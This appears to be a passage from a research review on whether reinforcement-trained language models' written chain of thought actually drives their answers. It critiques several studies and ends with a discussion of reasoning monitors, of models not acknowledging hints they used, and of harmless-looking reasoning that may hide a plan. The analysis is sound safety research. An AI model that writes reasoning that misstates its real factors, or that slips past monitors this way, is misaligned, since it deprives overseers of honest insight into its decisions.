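This conclusion depends on which models count as reinforcement-trained. Basu and Chakraborty state that xAI had not disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, so they classified the model by its behaviour. Their argument is circular because they put Grok-4 in the group without reinforcement learning on the grounds that its steps had little effect, then used it as evidence that such models produce decorative reasoning.

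The two DeepSeek models in the reinforcement-trained group are distilled versions of R1, trained by imitation rather than rewards, so o4-mini is the only model in the group trained with rewards. The "general-purpose" models may also have had reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues describe RLVR as a standard part of post-training, and Basu and Chakraborty list GPT-OSS-120B as general-purpose, but Han, Lee and Do (2026) test it as a reasoning model in *RFEval*.

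The results for o4-mini are also hard to believe. OpenAI hides this model's chain of thought, so the steps in the experiment came from the explanation in its visible reply. In every test, o4-mini could reread the review and reason again in its hidden chain of thought, so it should have repeated its original answer nearly every time. Random guessing between "positive" and "negative" would have matched that answer about half the time, but with one step o4-mini matched it in only 1.6% of cases. When the researchers only shuffled the sentences, the answer changed 91% of the time.

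One possible explanation is that many replies contained no usable answer and the scoring program counted them as changed. A scoring error did affect another model in the study, Claude Opus, whose necessity on sorting news articles by topic fell from 73% to 3.5% when the researchers corrected the program that extracted its answers.

Kimi-K2.5's scaffolding result raises the same doubt. When the model had to answer directly, it classified 3% of the film reviews correctly, and 0% in a further check with three different prompts. Basu and Chakraborty argue that this rules out a formatting problem, but a model that gave usable answers would get about half right by guessing.

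Low necessity can also be misleading, because reasoning often repeats information. Suppose a model writes "4 boxes of 6 pencils make 24", then "24 − 5 = 19", then "the answer is 19". If any one line is removed, the other two are enough to recover 19, so each line has zero necessity, even if the model needed to write all three to reach the answer.

Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, removing one step can change the answer at most 1/k of the time. They infer that GPT-5.4, with a necessity of 0.1%, would need at least 1,000 routes. But their formula gives 1,000 as the maximum. Two complete routes are enough for a necessity of zero, because removing a step from one leaves the other intact.

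Their experiment with artificial reviews is more informative. When a review contained a single clue, necessity was between 3% and 18% for three models that they had classed as decorative. It rose to between 28% and 35% when the clues conflicted, as in a review that criticised the acting but praised the story. So the same model can depend on its steps more in some tasks than in others.

### Following models through training

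Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-tuned model, on 40 puzzle-like tasks. They measured its reasoning before and after training instead of comparing different companies' models.

Their first measure, causal importance, cuts the reasoning off after each token and makes the model answer at once. Let p_k be the probability of the model's final answer after k tokens of reasoning, and p_T its probability after all T tokens. Then

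causal importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer a probability of 90% from the start, causal importance is zero. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the reasoning and 90% from then on, it is about 0.27, measured in bits.

The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether someone else could follow the text. A program deletes the answer from the reasoning, and GPT-4o-mini then tries to work out the answer from what remains, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if the two results match and 0 otherwise. High sufficiency is a good sign here because it concerns the whole text, whereas in Basu and Chakraborty's test a model is marked down if a single step is enough.

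Causal importance decreased on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency decreased on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which means the model's answer was practically settled before it wrote any reasoning. A Llama model trained on the number puzzle futoshiki eventually wrote "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks with smaller gains, sufficiency fell in 63% of cases. The 50-point threshold isn't strict, since both measures also rose on difficult competition mathematics, where accuracy improved by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. Causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 on that task, and sufficiency rose from 0.23 to 0.42.

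To explain the pattern, Yu and colleagues trained more models on the same tasks but made them answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models were about 5 points more accurate on average than models that wrote reasoning. On the other tasks, the models that wrote reasoning were 18 points more accurate. Reinforcement learning seems to produce reasoning that has little effect on the answer mainly when the model can learn the task without reasoning.

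### Easy and hard tasks

If this explanation is right, the same model should depend on its reasoning more when a task is harder. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by altering one step in a correct solution, deleting everything after it and making the model continue from there. Unlike Basu and Chakraborty, they did not ask for the answer in a separate turn, because that lets the model solve the problem again from the question.

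Gemma-2-9B, an instruction-tuned model, followed the altered step to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, where its normal accuracy was 86.5%. The rate was 22.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (normal accuracy 74.8%), and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (normal accuracy 57.9%). The mathematics alterations changed numbers or operations, while the others inserted false claims, so the rates aren't fully comparable. But when the researchers used the same five kinds of false claim on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, the rates were still 12 to 24 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard.

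Jia and Mu report that difficulty accounts for almost all of the variation their statistical model explains. The kind of alteration also seems to matter. On the arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, changed numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, compared with at most 24.2% for false claims. Some errors on hard questions may have nothing to do with the alteration. Human annotators judged that the model had not used the altered step in 40% of one group of BIG-Bench Hard errors that seemed to result from it.

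A distilled version of R1 followed altered steps less often than ordinary models did, which seems to conflict with the high necessity that Basu and Chakraborty found in larger distilled versions. But a model that notices and corrects a planted mistake has used the written reasoning even though its answer stays the same, and a test that looks only for changed answers can't distinguish this from ignoring the text. Jia and Mu used a language model to separate the two, but the share of unaffected responses it classed as ignoring the alteration ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on its instructions.

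The two main findings therefore agree that written reasoning affects the answer more when the model can't solve the problem without it. This still doesn't support the claim that reinforcement learning itself creates the dependence. Training could increase it by teaching a model to solve problems that require written steps, or reduce it by teaching the model to solve the same problems without them.

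### Better reasoning that matters less

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, found a case of the second kind. They trained models to look at an image, describe its quality in writing and then give it a score. The reward depended on how well the scores agreed with people's ratings. To test the role of the written description, they replaced it with the model's description of a different image or with meaningless filler. The table shows the correlation between the models' scores and people's ratings of the original image, where 1 means the same ranking:

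| Model | Own description | Description of another image | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 7B, rewarded for accurate scores | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 7B, rewarded for correct rankings | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 32B, before reinforcement learning | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.59 |
| 32B, rewarded for accurate scores | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

Reinforcement learning improved the models' written reasoning but reduced their dependence on it. Before this training, a description of another image almost completely overrode the image itself. Afterwards, the 7-billion-parameter models largely ignored the description, while the larger model still relied on it to some extent. The descriptions had also become more useful: when the original 7B model received ones written by its trained versions, its correlation rose from 0.60 to at least 0.86.

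The filler results also help explain why studies disagree. Removing the text tests whether a model needs it, while replacing the text tests whether it can change the answer. Filler did no harm to the original models, so a removal test would suggest that their descriptions were unnecessary. Replacing the descriptions changed the scores drastically, so a replacement test would suggest that they mattered a great deal.

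### When the reasoning contradicts the answer

Han and colleagues inserted flawed reasoning at the start of a model's chain of thought and let the model continue. They counted an output as faithful only if it met two conditions. The reasoning and answer had to support the same conclusion, unless the model explained why it changed its conclusion, and the inserted text had to change the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer. Across 12 open models and 7,186 problems, 49.7% of outputs failed, mostly by breaking the first condition. Failures were most common in mathematics and code.

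By this definition, a model that spots the flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer counts as unfaithful, even though it handled the flaw well. Such cases can't account for most of the failures, because they meet the first condition.

Han and colleagues compared versions of the same model and found that adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning sometimes lowered faithfulness without lowering accuracy. Basu and Chakraborty cite the drop in faithfulness as 10 to 14 points, although this result conflicts with their own conclusion.

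*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline. The researchers applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, such as how many objects are present or which way an object is facing. Accuracy rose during training, but the reasoning and the answer agreed less often. In tests of published models, some produced reasoning that supported one option and then gave another as the answer, especially when the researchers had started the reasoning with a false statement. Results varied greatly between training runs with different seeds.

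These visual tasks seem to require little or no written reasoning. Zhao and colleagues prevented five published reinforcement-trained models from reasoning before they answered. Accuracy changed by less than 2.5 points in 23 of 25 comparisons and improved by more than 5 points in the other two.

Agreement between the reasoning and the answer is also a limited measure of faithfulness, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. A model that picks its answer first and then writes a justification will show perfect agreement. Agreement is therefore only weak evidence that the answer came from the stated conclusion, though a contradiction is good evidence that it didn't.

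### Whether supported answers help a model learn

Whether a model's reasoning supports its answer may also affect what the model can gain from reinforcement learning. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on very few problems, on data with many wrong labels, or with rewards based on the model's own outputs instead of correct answers.

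When trained on only eight problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took about 300 steps to reach its maximum reward and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached its maximum in 55 steps but gained only 10.8 points. A language model judged that Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that did not support them more often than Qwen's did, which suggests that Llama had memorised the answers. Llama's attempts were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety does not explain its smaller gain.

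Rahman and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama base models on 43,500 problems, using either long reasoning or only the final solutions. The models trained on long reasoning supported their answers better and gained more from later reinforcement learning, particularly after extra pretraining on mathematics. This fits the view that earlier training determines how much reinforcement learning can add.

It is less clear that better-supported answers caused the improvement, because long worked solutions also teach many other things, such as checking and breaking down a problem. On science questions, the judge rated nearly all the models' reasoning as supporting their answers, so the researchers had to combine this measure with variety to predict which models would learn well. They also didn't alter the reasoning to test whether the answers depended on it.

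### Rewarding reasoning that matters

Yu and colleagues tried two ways to make models rely more on their reasoning. In the first, they chose eight tasks on which both causal importance and sufficiency had ended near zero, and fine-tuned the model on a few solutions written by o3-mini before applying RLVR. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Accuracy also improved. In the second, they added either measure to the reward, without using any examples. Both measures rose, and final accuracy stayed about the same, though the model learned more slowly at first. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, but the improvement remained when the researchers removed such copies.

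Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, found a cost. They cut a model's reasoning off partway and gave it to three other models to finish. The first model earned a reward whenever another model reached the same answer. The researchers then measured how often the model acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer, and how much of its reasoning it needed in order to answer correctly (on a scale from 0 to 1). The table shows average changes over four tests for Qwen3-14B:

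| Training | Accuracy (points) | Hints acknowledged (points) | Reasoning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for reasoning others can follow | −3.2 | +4.1 | +0.054 |
| Reward for correct answers | +2.8 | −2.3 | −0.040 |
| Both in one reward | −1.5 | −2.2 | −0.001 |
| Reward for acknowledging hints | −4.9 | +12.6 | −0.040 |
| Reward for reasoning others can follow, then SFT on correct answers | +1.8 | +2.5 | +0.033 |

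Rewarding the model for acknowledging hints made it do so much more often, but it needed less of its written reasoning to reach its answers. A developer who trained on a single measure of faithfulness could therefore improve the score without making the answers depend more on the reasoning.

The combined reward failed here, although a similar combination worked for Yu and colleagues. The weights may explain part of the difference. Yu and colleagues weighted the two goals equally, while this paper's formula gave 3 points for a correct answer and up to 9 for agreement from the other models. Training for the two goals in separate stages avoided the conflict, but the gains of two or three points are small, and one of the four tests had only 120 questions.

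Zhao and colleagues rewarded an answer only if it was correct and agreed with the reasoning. This kept the answers and reasoning consistent. But when they combined this reward with training examples that contained true and false captions, the model learned to follow helpful captions instead of working out which ones to trust.

Basu and Chakraborty tried the most direct approach, rewarding a 1.5-billion-parameter model when removing a step of its reasoning changed its answer. They did not measure whether the steps were necessary after training, so it is unclear whether the method worked. A model might also earn this reward by changing its answer whenever any sentence is missing.

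### What a reader can infer from plausible steps

A user who can check every step doesn't need to know whether the model used those steps to reach its answer, because a valid proof is valid however the model produced it. Without such a check, a correct answer is only weak evidence that the steps are right. Yu and colleagues give an example of a model's reasoning after RLVR on a problem that asks for the area between y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|. The region is a square with an area of 4.5. The model describes it as a triangle with the wrong corners, multiplies half of 6 by 1.5 and also gets 4.5. Another reader could easily recover the correct answer from the text, even though the argument is wrong.

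Auditors, however, usually want to know which factors influenced a decision, and written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal them. In earlier research cited by Jia and Mu, reasoning models that had used a hint acknowledged it less than 20% of the time. Auditors therefore have to change the suspected factor while keeping everything else the same. Li and colleagues did this with a model trained on images accompanied by an unverified "preliminary rating", which usually matched the image's real quality. Changing the rating from 1.5 to 4.5 raised the model's score for the same image by 1.37 points on average. Such a test has to be repeated for each model and task.

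Depending more on written reasoning isn't always safer, because a model that follows its reasoning closely may also follow a false step inserted into it. Jia and Mu point out that models increasingly read text from tools, retrieved documents and other models, any of which could introduce such a step. Basu and Chakraborty report that models with higher scores on their test were more likely to accept a wrong answer suggested to them, but the correlation was based on only 11 models and was not statistically significant.

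A monitor is a person or program that reads a model's reasoning for signs of errors or misconduct. Jia and Mu argue that on easy tasks a monitor learns nothing from the reasoning because the answer doesn't depend on it, while on hard tasks a wrong step affects the answer before anyone can intervene. Their evidence supports the first concern better than the second. On hard tasks, the reasoning is more likely to contain the step that caused a mistake, and a monitor that reads it could still stop the mistake before anyone acts on the answer. Their experiments used planted errors in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and did not test a working monitor or deliberate misconduct.

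A harmful plan in the reasoning is a reason to investigate, whether or not it determined the answer. Reasoning without one is harder to interpret. A monitor can learn more by having the model do the same task without written reasoning. If accuracy hardly changes, the model could have done the work without writing it down, so harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence that it has no harmful plan. If accuracy drops sharply, the reasoning probably contains work that the model needed, and a monitor has a better chance of seeing how it reached the answer. Even then, the model may write out its calculations without giving its reasons for choosing them.
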